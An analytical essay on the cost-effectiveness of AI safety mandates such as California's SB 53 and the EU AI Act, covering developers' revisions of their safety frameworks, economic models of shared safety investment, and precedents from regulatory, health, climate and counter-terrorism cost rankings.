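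One proposal is to use *automatability triggers*, clauses that keep a law from taking effect until software can do most of the work of complying with it. A sample clause concerns a ban on exporting models without permission if they make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test can check a model for no more than $10,000 while misclassifying at most 1 percent of safe models and 1 percent of dangerous ones. This would limit the testing cost for every company the law binds, whereas a revenue threshold only exempts small companies.

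The danger is that models become able to help with pathogens before anyone has built a cheap and accurate test for that ability. The law would then remain suspended when people needed it most. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and say the choice depends on whether policymakers worry more about acting too early or too late. The accuracy requirement is less strict than it sounds. If 1 in 100 models were dangerous, a test that met it exactly would flag one safe model for every dangerous one.

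Automation would help most with rules that apply to many businesses. If software cut California's 120 hours to 12, the highest official total would fall from $354 million to $35 million. A frontier developer would save a much smaller share of its costs. In a hypothetical case where paperwork costs it $0.8 million a year and delay costs $4.5 million, automating all the paperwork would cut the total by only 15 percent.

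Some costs would remain even with excellent software. O'Keefe and Frazier note that AI agents can't guard a data centre and that some forms of testing need people by design. Software also can't shorten a waiting period written into law, such as a rule that developers keep a new model's weights private for six months.

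## What mandates achieve

A mandate does little to lower risk unless it meets several conditions. It has to cover the developers whose models create the risk, and it has to make them do something they would not have done otherwise. That change has to make harm less likely without shifting the risk to developers the law doesn't reach.

### From a duty to a lower risk

Most of these steps multiply:

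reduction in risk = R × c × b × e − D

R is the risk without the mandate, and c is the share of it that comes from covered developers. The change in behaviour, b, is the share of the covered risk for which the law makes developers take a safety measure they would otherwise skip. The measure's effect, e, is the fraction of risk it removes where developers newly adopt it. D is the risk that moves to developers the law doesn't cover.

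D also depends on behaviour, because a law that changes nothing gives no customer a reason to go elsewhere. If the displaced risk equals a fraction m of the risk for which behaviour changed, the formula becomes

reduction in risk = R × c × b × (e − m)

Suppose AI poses a 1 percent risk of extinction and a law requires outside testing before release. Covered developers account for 70 percent of the risk. The law leads to new testing for 20 percent of that share, because some developers already test and others do the minimum. Where testing is new, it removes 30 percent of the risk, but displacement adds back 5 percentage points, leaving a net reduction of 25 percent. The law then lowers the risk of extinction by 1 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.035 percentage points, which is only 3.5 percent of the original risk, even though it covers most of the industry and requires a fairly good measure.

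The table varies one factor at a time. All the figures are invented, but the widths of the ranges reflect how much evidence there is for each factor.

| Factor | Middle value | Range | Reduction in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk covered (c) | 70% | 50–90% | 0.025–0.045 |
| Change in behaviour (b) | 20% | 2–60% | 0.0035–0.105 |
| Effect of the measure (e) | 30% | 10–50% | 0.007–0.063 |
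| Displacement (m) | 5% | 0–15% | 0.042–0.021 |

Analysts know least about how much a mandate changes developers' behaviour. They can list the companies above a threshold and test some safety measures in experiments, but nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the law.

Under the formula, a mandate raises the risk if m is larger than e, and stricter compliance then raises it further. For a law meant to prevent extinction, this possibility matters far more than the cost of paperwork. At the earlier value of $33 trillion per percentage point, even a hundredth of the risk reduction in the example would be worth about $12 billion.

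### How much of the risk the laws cover

California's SB 53 concerns *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The privacy lawyer Haley Fine points out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that a company that builds a product on someone else's model is very unlikely to fall under the law, even if it fine-tunes that model. The EU AI Act covers both these companies and model developers.

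The share of risk that SB 53 covers therefore depends on the harm. It probably covers much of the risk of losing control over the most capable systems, since few companies train them. It covers little of the risk from the everyday accidents that Jackson worries about, because many of them depend on how hospitals, banks and software firms use a model. Coverage of catastrophic risk could also shrink if developers below the threshold learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

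### What companies risk by not complying

Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For most violations of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

Suppose that complying would delay a release by a month and cost this company $50 million in profit. A $1 million fine would not make compliance worthwhile even if the state were certain to impose it, whereas a $600 million fine would if the chance of punishment exceeded about 8 percent. Many companies will comply anyway because they also care about their reputation and about staff who might report them, but California's fine adds little to those motives.

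Some developers may rationally decide not to comply with a disclosure mandate if complying carries a greater legal risk than the penalty. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but an honest disclosure could expose a developer to much more serious copyright or privacy claims. Requiring safety incident reports could create the same problem if the reports helped injured people sue.

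The first public dispute over SB 53 arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Nolan (2026). Breaking those commitments would violate the law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The dispute shows that the law gives outsiders a standard to hold companies to, but it does not yet show that the state will enforce that standard.

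### What developers did to their frameworks

The best early evidence on behaviour comes from developers' frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers, commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration of research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. It dropped both the number and the dates from the new version, while describing the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

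Zhu also counted 173 new commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. Adding these to the strengthened commitments gives about 250 gains, slightly more than the 230 losses. These counts don't show whether the frameworks improved overall, because losing one promise to stop training could matter more than gaining a dozen promises to publish something.

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu checked whether a reader could tell from the developer's own account which commitments had changed and in which direction. A reader could not tell for 64 percent of changes. The figure was 70 percent for weakened commitments and 52 percent for strengthened ones. In about half of the cases where a reader could not tell, the account still named the commitment or the type of commitment.

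| | Revisions before SB 53 took effect | Revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the developer's account did not fully identify | 60% | 67% |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% | 72% |

Neither difference is strong evidence of the law's effect, because the first row covers only three revisions before the law and five after. Still, the figures give no sign that requiring developers to justify changes made those changes easier to see. A developer can comply by explaining in general terms why its framework changed, without listing what changed.

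Zhu counted 44 material changes in the framework xAI published in June 2026 and found no explanation for them. That doesn't establish a violation, because the statute leaves "material modification" undefined and Zhu applies his own definition to individual commitments. Still, the lack of explanation seems an obvious place for a regulator to start asking questions.

The law seems to have changed some documents. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In one section, Anthropic follows the statute's wording on revisions almost exactly and also promises a changelog. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

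These percentages are all rough. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, helped to code the changes, and no second person coded them independently. Two other Claude models' codings broadly matched Zhu's on which changes weakened a commitment, but matched less often on how well the developer had announced them. Above all, the study measures promises, and a company can drop a promise but continue the practice, or leave the promise in place but do the work badly.

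Even less is known about the EU's Code of Practice, since enforcement of the underlying duties began only in August 2026. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The AI Office could repeat Zhu's analysis for every signatory.

### Competition and voluntary promises

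If companies would do the right thing anyway, a mandate changes little. Supporters of mandates reply that good practice won't last when it makes a company lose ground to competitors. If they are right, a law that only preserves today's practice achieves more each year, because what companies would do without it keeps getting worse.

An invented example shows why two well-meaning companies might both be careless. Being careful costs a company $1 billion, and if only one company is careful, it also loses $3 billion in sales to the other. Each company values the resulting safety at $2 billion if one company is careful and $4 billion if both are.

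| | The other company is careful | The other company is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Gains $3 billion | Loses $2 billion |
| Careless | Gains $5 billion | Gains nothing |

Each of the two companies earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both are careless and end up with nothing instead of $3 billion each. A rule that binds both companies helps, and both should welcome it. They can't rely on promises instead, because each company does better by breaking its promise.

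In the best-known real case, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

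The exception for close rivals rests on a reasonable argument. If one careful company stops while others continue, the danger may arrive just as soon, and the company that stopped will have less influence over how the industry handles it. Zhu notes that Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that bound it alone, but its account did not fully identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes.

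That reasoning is almost exactly the case for a mandate. A company that refuses to pause alone might accept a pause that also applied to its rivals, and only a government can impose one on all of them. A RAND report on security at AI developers also identifies competitive pressure as a problem for voluntary commitments. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, competitive dynamics ranked among the five risks with the most severe expected harm.

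The case gives weaker support to the laws that now exist. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic changed its policy, but it didn't prevent the change, because it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification. To solve the problem in the example, a law would have to bind enough of the competitors that matter and set a minimum that they can't rewrite. A state can bind only the companies within its jurisdiction.

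One company's decision also can't show how much of the weakening of safety commitments across the industry is due to competition. Developers wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience with dangerous capabilities, and some of the commitments they dropped may have been bad. Pressure could also come from sources other than law. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that large customers, investors and insurers could reward safer developers by including safety criteria in their contracts and checks. Their evidence comes from interviews, earlier research and five tabletop exercises, so it shows what these organisations could do but not how much it would reduce risk.

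### How well the required measures work

Forcing companies to adopt a measure helps only if the measure works, which is uncertain for many measures. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that even with the political will to legislate, much would remain unknown about how to make current models safe. It lists a few reasonable standards, such as not releasing models that can contribute to developing chemical or biological weapons, but favours incentives that reward developers for safety.

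Experts in the MIT survey expected better safeguards to make catastrophic outcomes from AI less likely. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. On current trends, they gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With pragmatic safeguards, only five types remained above 10 percent, according to MIT Sloan.

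This result doesn't give a value for e, although the effect sounds large. A risk that falls from 11 percent to 9 crosses the threshold with little improvement, while one that falls from 60 percent to 15 still counts among the five. The types of risk also overlap, so the researchers warn against combining the probabilities. And the experts were asked to imagine that the safeguards had already been implemented, which is what a mandate has to bring about.

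### When one company's duty changes another's effort

Several companies usually contribute to the safety of an AI product. One trains a general model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as answering medical questions. A legal duty on either company changes how much safety work is worthwhile for the other, which can make the product less safe overall.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this as a game. The developer first brings the model to a safety level x. The specialist then raises it to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals y, and the two companies split it. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. If δ is the developer's share, their profits in the simplest version are

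developer: δy − x²

specialist: (1 − δ)y − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until any further increase would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. If the companies split revenue equally, each adds 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.5.

Suppose a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49. The developer can cut its contribution to zero because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist still earns a tiny profit, so it stays in business and does exactly what the law requires. The product ends up slightly less safe than without any law. The table applies the same formulas to other duties, always with an equal split.

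| Minimum required by law | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 from the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

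If the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 0.5, the minimum raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, and the harmful range is wider when the developer's share is larger.

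The most encouraging case is the last row, where the law binds both companies. Safety doubles, and both earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't have reached this result by agreement. If the developer had voluntarily contributed 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25 and leaving the product's safety at 0.75. The developer would then have earned 0.125, less than it did without regulation. The law lets each company rely on the other to contribute, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

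The American frontier laws most resemble the fifth row, since they bind developers but not specialists. In the model, that raises safety at the developer's expense. But the model assumes a minimum level of safety that nobody violates, and these laws don't set one. It also assumes that customers pay for every improvement in safety. That is plausible when the risk is a chatbot giving bad medical advice, but much less so when it is an AI system helping someone attack people who never bought it.

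Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In his model, one provider sells access to several competing firms, and the firms bear the cost of accidents. Both sides can collect more data to train the model to behave safely. The accident cost per unit of output is

h ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the amount of safety data a firm collects, n is the amount the provider collects, h is the size of the possible loss, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own.

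Each firm aims for a certain total and collects whatever the provider hasn't supplied. Suppose the firms want a total of 100 and the provider's data is worth 40, so they add 60. If a law then requires the provider to supply 70, the firms cut their contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100. Requiring the provider to supply 130 would raise the total to 130, because the firms can't cut their contribution below zero. Requiring the firms to reach a total of 80 changes nothing, since they already reach 100.

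The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how companies that adapt AI models behave without a law. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist normally adds the same amount of safety however safe the developer's model is, but a weak legal minimum makes it add more when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, the firms already compensate in this way without a law, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new reason to cut back. Which model fits better depends on whether companies that adapt AI models check how safe the original is and adjust their own work. Neither paper measures this, but a survey of these companies could.

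In Tsoy's model, a moderate duty on the provider can be useful even when total safety stays the same. The provider's data helps every firm, so it is often cheaper for the provider to collect data than for each firm to collect its own. The provider collects too little because it has to bargain over fees and gets only part of what the firms gain.

Strict duties never lower safety investment as long as everyone stays in the market, but they do lower profits. If profits fall far enough, firms stop using the AI model or its provider leaves the market. The economic model doesn't cover where customers go next. If they switch to a less safe provider not covered by the law, that could cancel the benefit. Subsidies for safety work avoid this danger because they raise both investment and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them.

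Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only ordinary failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. His results therefore suggest what to watch for when designing a mandate, but they can't quantify the benefit of SB 53 or the EU's Code.

### A panel that doubted strict rules

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) is a RAND Delphi study in which experts compared mandates with gentler approaches. The panel of 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy answered three rounds of questions in January and February 2025. They assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures as incentives for developers to lower the risk of a catastrophe.

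The experts were not enthusiastic about any of the categories. As a group, they rated most as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most.

| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Mandatory safety standards |
| | Government restrictions on who may develop or use AI |

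The panel also thought Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive rules within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore recommend measures that don't depend on the federal government, including well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

Opponents of mandates can fairly cite the panel's judgments as evidence that informed people doubt strict rules. But the panel judged desirability and feasibility, so its judgments don't show that voluntary standards reduce more risk per dollar. Feasibility matters to a foundation deciding which campaign to fund, but a legislator who already has the votes for an audit law can ignore it.

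A campaign with a low chance of success can still be the more cost-effective choice, even for a foundation. In a hypothetical case, a campaign for mandatory audits has a 5 percent chance of success and would lower a risk by 0.1 percentage points if it succeeded. A campaign for voluntary standards has a 50 percent chance and would lower the same risk by 0.005 points. The expected reduction is 0.005 points for the audit campaign and 0.0025 points for the standards campaign, so the audit campaign is twice as cost-effective if they cost the same.

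The panel's judgements are also old for this field, since it finished before California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws and before the testing accidents of 2026. Illinois has since mandated yearly audits of procedure, which supports the recommendation to look to the states. It also shows that mandatory audits, which the panel rated among the least promising measures, were politically possible, at least in a mild form. A new panel might still rank them last. To help compare costs and benefits, it should ask separately how likely a measure is to pass, how much it would change what developers do, and how much risk that change would remove.

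## Cost-effectiveness rankings in other policy areas

Economists have ranked safety policies by what they achieve per dollar since at least the 1980s. The longest-running dispute is over American health and safety rules, which resemble AI mandates in that a government sets the duty and companies pay much of the cost. Health care has the best-supported rankings. In climate policy, two well-known studies rank research and regulation in opposite orders. In counter-terrorism, nobody knows how likely the danger is.

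### Forty-four safety rules

The most influential ranking of safety rules appeared in 1986 in *A Review of the Record*, by John Morrall, an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The paper compared 44 federal rules by cost per life saved, including some that agencies had only proposed and some they had rejected.

He started from the agencies' forecasts, accepting most of their cost figures but lowering some of their benefit estimates. For example, where an agency assumed that a safety rule would prevent every accident it addressed, he often assumed it would prevent about half. He counted fifty avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life saved. He discounted both costs and lives at 10 percent a year.

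The rows below come from the full table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*.

| Rule | Status in 1986 | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering columns, 1967 | Final | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Air bags or automatic seat belts, 1984 | Final | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water, 1979 | Final | 322 | $300,000 |
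| Asbestos at work, 1972 | Final | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Arsenic at work, 1978 | Final | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| The hormone DES in cattle feed, 1979 | Final | 68 | $132 million |
| Formaldehyde at work, 1985 | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

The median rule against accidents cost $500,000 per life saved, and the median rule against cancer cost $37.6 million. At those prices, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through accident rules or 27 through cancer rules, if enough similar rules remain to be written. Morrall thought the difference came largely from the statutes. Accident laws usually require "reasonable" or "practicable" rules, while cancer laws require something close to absolute protection.

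He warned that his figures were averages. In a proposed rule on grain dust, most of the lives saved came from large export elevators and most of the cost from small country ones. A rule for the export elevators alone would have been much more cost-effective than the full rule. An AI mandate that covered both frontier developers and thousands of small firms could show the same pattern.

### The dispute over the table

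Scholars and politicians cited the table for years without examining it. In 1998, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling compared it to an urban legend in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*. Many of the costliest rules had never taken effect, often because the agency had decided that they weren't worth the money. None of the eleven most expensive entries in Morrall's table was a final rule. Rejecting a bad proposal is a good decision, so these entries are poor evidence that regulators waste money. Even without the proposed and rejected rules, the range runs from $100,000 to $132 million per life saved.

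Discounting has a larger effect. Heinzerling reports that the arsenic rule's 11.7 lives a year shrink to about 0.35 after discounting, because cancer develops slowly. That is equivalent to a delay of about 37 years. With the same cost and the same delay, other discount rates give very different results:

| Discount rate | Lives counted per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7 | $2.8 million |
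| 3% | 3.9 | $8.2 million |
| 5% | 1.9 | $17 million |
| 10% | 0.35 | $92.5 million |

A safer steering column starts saving lives as soon as people drive the new cars, so discounting hardly changes its cost per life saved. The arsenic rule costs 925 times as much per life saved as the steering column at a 10 percent discount rate, and about 28 times as much without discounting.

Morrall argues for discounting lives because costs and benefits need the same treatment. If an analyst discounts only costs, a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years looks better than an equally expensive one that saves 99 today. Donohue (1999) also sided with the economists in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*. A common argument for discounting is that money saved now could earn interest and pay for more life-saving later, so without discounting it would always seem better to wait.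 Heinzerling answers that the price of saving a life may rise in the meantime, and that nobody can remove a carcinogen that people have already breathed in.

Morrall is right that the discount rate should be consistent, but it doesn't have to be as high as 10 percent. The choice between 3 and 10 percent changes the arsenic figure by a factor of eleven. The choice of rate also matters when an AI safety funder compares a mandate that works next year with research that may produce benefits in twenty years.

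Heinzerling also objects that the table leaves out illnesses nobody can quantify, damage to ecosystems, and values such as fairness. She calculates that all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life saved if the agencies' own estimates of benefits are used, without Morrall's adjustments.

Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, replied that most of the specific criticism rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He extended the comparison to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001 and again found wide differences in cost-effectiveness, with rules against accidents and heart disease ranking above rules against cancer.

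The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the conclusion that many are wasteful. Accident rules can rank above cancer rules at almost any discount rate because their benefits arrive sooner. But Morrall thought roughly half of the final rules were worth their cost, while nearly all are by Heinzerling's figures. A legislature that has to choose one rule can use the ranking, but to decide which rules to repeal, it first has to settle on a discount rate and decide how to treat uncounted benefits.

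### Sixty thousand lives a year

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues at Harvard widened the comparison from regulations to anything that prevents early deaths, including surgery, vaccines and advice from doctors. They collected estimates for 587 interventions and revised them where possible to make them comparable. They measured benefit in years of life, so preventing a child's death counted for more than preventing an old person's.

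Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost $99 billion per year of life saved. Controls on toxic substances were the least cost-effective of the three broad categories, behind medicine and the prevention of fatal injuries. In a later summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank, Tengs adds that the median regulation considered by the Environmental Protection Agency cost 100 times as much per year of life saved as the median standard for highways or consumer products.

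To illustrate the value of ranking, the summary uses ten interventions on which Americans spent about $210 million a year. Tengs compared what the same money would save if people chose among the interventions in different ways.

| How to choose | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Actual spending | 7,645 |
| Largest total benefit first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest first | 8,367 |
| Most people affected first | 8,999 |
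| Most cost-effective first | 9,325 |

Ranking by cost-effectiveness saves 22 percent more years of life than actual spending, but less than 4 percent more than the next-best method. Its advantage over choosing by total benefit comes almost entirely from one small program, screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease. Full screening would save 961 years of life for about $227,000. An official who funds the largest benefits first would never fund the screening, because heart transplants would use up the money.

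In a second study, Tengs and her Harvard colleague John Graham applied the same reasoning to 185 interventions with national data. These cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective ones would save 1,230,000 years of life, roughly twice as many, a gain that Tengs and Graham expressed as 60,200 additional lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as before and keep $31.1 billion. That is more than the total spending, presumably because some interventions, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

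### Money that nobody was spending

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 185 interventions against the original sources. Ninety were environmental measures, and the EPA had never implemented 79 of those. Tengs had testified that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 interventions of any kind. The study therefore treated at least 59 measures that no agency required as at least partly implemented.

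Tengs explained that the experts she consulted thought companies might have adopted some of the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling considers this implausible for measures that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved, and she is probably right.

An error of this kind treats money that was never spent as available for other uses. In a hypothetical example, an analyst records $100 million of spending on a rule that nobody follows, then transfers it to a treatment that saves a year of life for $10,000. The analyst wrongly concludes that the transfer would save 10,000 years of life.

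But the error can't account for much of the 60,000 lives. The 139 government regulations in the data cost $4.11 billion a year in total. If the disputed measures are among them, at most about a fifth of the $21.4 billion was never spent. Without that money, the ideal plan would have to drop its least cost-effective items, which cost up to about $600,000 per year of life saved. If everything it dropped cost at least $100,000 per year of life saved, the plan would lose at most about 41,000 years of life, compared with a claimed gain of about 636,000.

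The study's implications for regulation are much less secure. Tengs reports that moving the $4.11 billion to the most cost-effective regulations would raise the years of life saved from 94,000 to 211,000, but spending that never took place could make up a large part of that $4.11 billion. Heinzerling also found that 81 of the 90 environmental measures fell under provisions that had since lapsed or stopped working in practice. Some measures appeared several times with different estimates, including five entries for radiation controls at phosphorus plants.

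Politicians nevertheless used the study mainly against regulation. Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending was "statistical murder" and cited the 60,000 lives as a reason to reform federal agencies. But over half of the potential gain was in medicine, and less than 2 percent came from moving money within the EPA. Tengs protested that the research wasn't about the EPA. In 2001 Graham became head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, although 37 senators voted against him.

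In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) defended the basic finding that moving resources to more cost-effective interventions would save more lives for the same money. The arithmetic is hard to dispute. Tengs also argued that counting years of life doesn't discriminate against the elderly, because five more years count the same at any age. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, Heinzerling (2002) pointed out that people with only five years to gain are mostly old or sick.

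She also asked why the study took money only from programmes that save lives, when the country spends billions on farm subsidies and consumer goods. Comparisons of AI safety research with mandates similarly leave out other spending, such as computing power for the next model, which may be a developer's largest expense.

### Why health care is easier to rank

The Disease Control Priorities project ranks interventions against a wide range of diseases, mainly for use in poorer countries. *Intervention Cost-Effectiveness* (Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles, 2006) describes the unit that makes this possible, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, with illnesses weighted by severity. For example, if someone lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies 30 years early, the loss is 10 × 0.2 + 30 = 32 DALYs.

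With disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), an analyst can compare a vaccine that prevents deaths with an operation that restores sight. The weights involve value judgments, but once people accept them, the same weights apply to every intervention. Laxminarayan and colleagues treat dollars per DALY as only one consideration in a decision.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar programme, WHO-CHOICE, which compares each intervention with a hypothetical situation in which the health system provides none of them. Analysts can therefore question existing spending as well as new proposals. An AI equivalent would compare both research and mandates with a world that had neither, rather than taking current safety budgets as given.

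The other advantage of health care is the randomised trial, which uses an untreated group to measure directly what would have happened without the treatment. Suppose researchers give a $10 vaccine to half of 200,000 children, chosen at random. If 800 vaccinated children die and 1,000 unvaccinated ones do, the vaccine prevented about 200 deaths for $1 million, or $5,000 per death. Allowing for chance, the true number of deaths prevented is probably between about 117 and 283, so the cost per death prevented is probably between $3,500 and $8,600.

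AI mandates are hard to test in randomised trials because researchers cannot randomly assign catastrophes, and a law usually binds every company above its threshold at the same time. In the earlier example of a testing law, the estimated share of behaviour the law changes ran from 2 to 60 percent, a thirty-fold range, compared with less than three-fold for the vaccine. Regulators could still run trials on some parts of a mandate. For example, a regulator could send detailed guidance to half of the companies that report incidents, then compare the quality of the two groups' reports. This would measure an intermediate output rather than a reduction in risk, but it would narrow one of the widest ranges.

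Randomised trials support only some of the entries in health rankings, because the rankings also include measures for whole populations, which are harder to test. An analyst can combine the results of a drug trial with records of how many people have the disease, but there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes.

### Two opposite rankings in climate policy

Climate policy is the closest precedent for comparing research with regulation, and the leading studies disagree. In *Environmental and Technology Policies for Climate Mitigation* (2008), the economists Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell compared ways of cutting emissions from American power generation. They found that a research subsidy was the most expensive single way to reach an emissions target and a price on emissions was the cheapest, while a mix of policies cost less than any single one. In 2009 the Copenhagen Consensus,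 a project that ranks solutions to global problems, asked a panel of economists how to spend money on climate change. The panel ranked research near the top and carbon taxes at the bottom.

The two studies measured cost-effectiveness differently. Fischer and Newell fixed the reduction in emissions and looked for the cheapest way to achieve it. Research makes renewable energy cheaper, but with research alone, power companies have no reason to burn less coal in the meantime, and customers have no reason to use less electricity. Meeting the whole target through research subsidies alone is therefore very expensive. The Copenhagen panel had no emissions target and looked for the largest benefit from a given budget, so research could rank well by producing large reductions later.

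Suppose a carbon tax costs $10 billion and cuts emissions by 20 units this decade, while $10 billion spent on research cuts them by 4 units this decade and another 60 units thirty years from now. Which option is more cost-effective depends on how much weight the later cuts get.

| Question | Carbon tax | Research |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to cut 20 units this decade? | $10 billion | At least $50 billion |
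| How many units does $10 billion cut in total? | 20 | 64 |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 20 | 29 |
| The same, discounted at 7% a year | 20 | 12 |

The tax is at least five times as cost-effective as research when the target is set for this decade. If the budget is fixed and there is no deadline, research is more cost-effective as long as the discount rate is below about 4.5 percent.

Neither ranking by units shows whether the tax is worth its cost. If avoiding one unit is worth $0.4 billion, the tax produces $8 billion in benefits for $10 billion, a net loss. Research at a 3 percent discount rate produces $11.5 billion in benefits, a small gain. At $1 billion a unit, both are clearly worthwhile. A panel that puts a low value on the damage from emissions will therefore rank an expensive tax at the bottom of its list. Fischer and Newell took the target as given, so they did not need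 to put a value on the damage.

"Research" also meant different things in the two rankings. Some of the research the Copenhagen panel favoured concerned climate engineering, which aims to cool the planet directly, while Fischer and Newell studied research that makes renewable power cheaper.

A mix of policies is cheaper because each one corrects a different problem. A price on emissions makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Even with that price, companies do too little research because they can't keep all the benefits of a better technology, and a research subsidy helps correct this. Each policy also becomes less cost-effective as it has to deliver more of the cut. In the example, suppose the cost of the tax rises with the square of the cut, and the first $1 billion of research delivers 2 of its 4 units this decade. The tax then has to cut only 18 units, which costs $8.1 billion,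 so the total is $9.1 billion instead of $10 billion.

For AI, the equivalent of an emissions target is a level of safety that developers must reach before they build systems with some dangerous ability. If such systems are near, the comparison resembles Fischer and Newell's. If they are decades away, the Copenhagen question fits better. Power companies facing a carbon tax already know how to burn less coal, but AI developers facing a mandate may not know how to make a very capable model safe, however much they spend. In that case, the mandate can reach its target only by stopping the model's release, unless researchers find another way.

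### Terrorism and unknown probabilities

Security agencies don't know how many attacks would occur without their work, so the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart use break-even analysis to assess American spending on homeland security. They calculate how many attacks a measure would have to prevent each year to justify its cost, then let readers judge whether that number is plausible. They concluded that much of the increase in spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 failed this test.

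Suppose a hypothetical programme costs $1 billion a year and halves the damage from attacks. If a typical attack would cause $100 million in damage, the programme breaks even only if there would otherwise be 20 attacks a year, which seems far too many for a country that rarely sees one. If a typical attack would cause $100 billion in damage, the programme breaks even at one attack every 50 years, a frequency about which reasonable people could disagree.

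The method avoids estimating a probability, but the result depends heavily on the size of the attack the analyst assumes. Defenders of a security programme will assume the worst case, and critics a typical one. The same will happen with AI, where one side may picture the end of humanity and the other a data leak.

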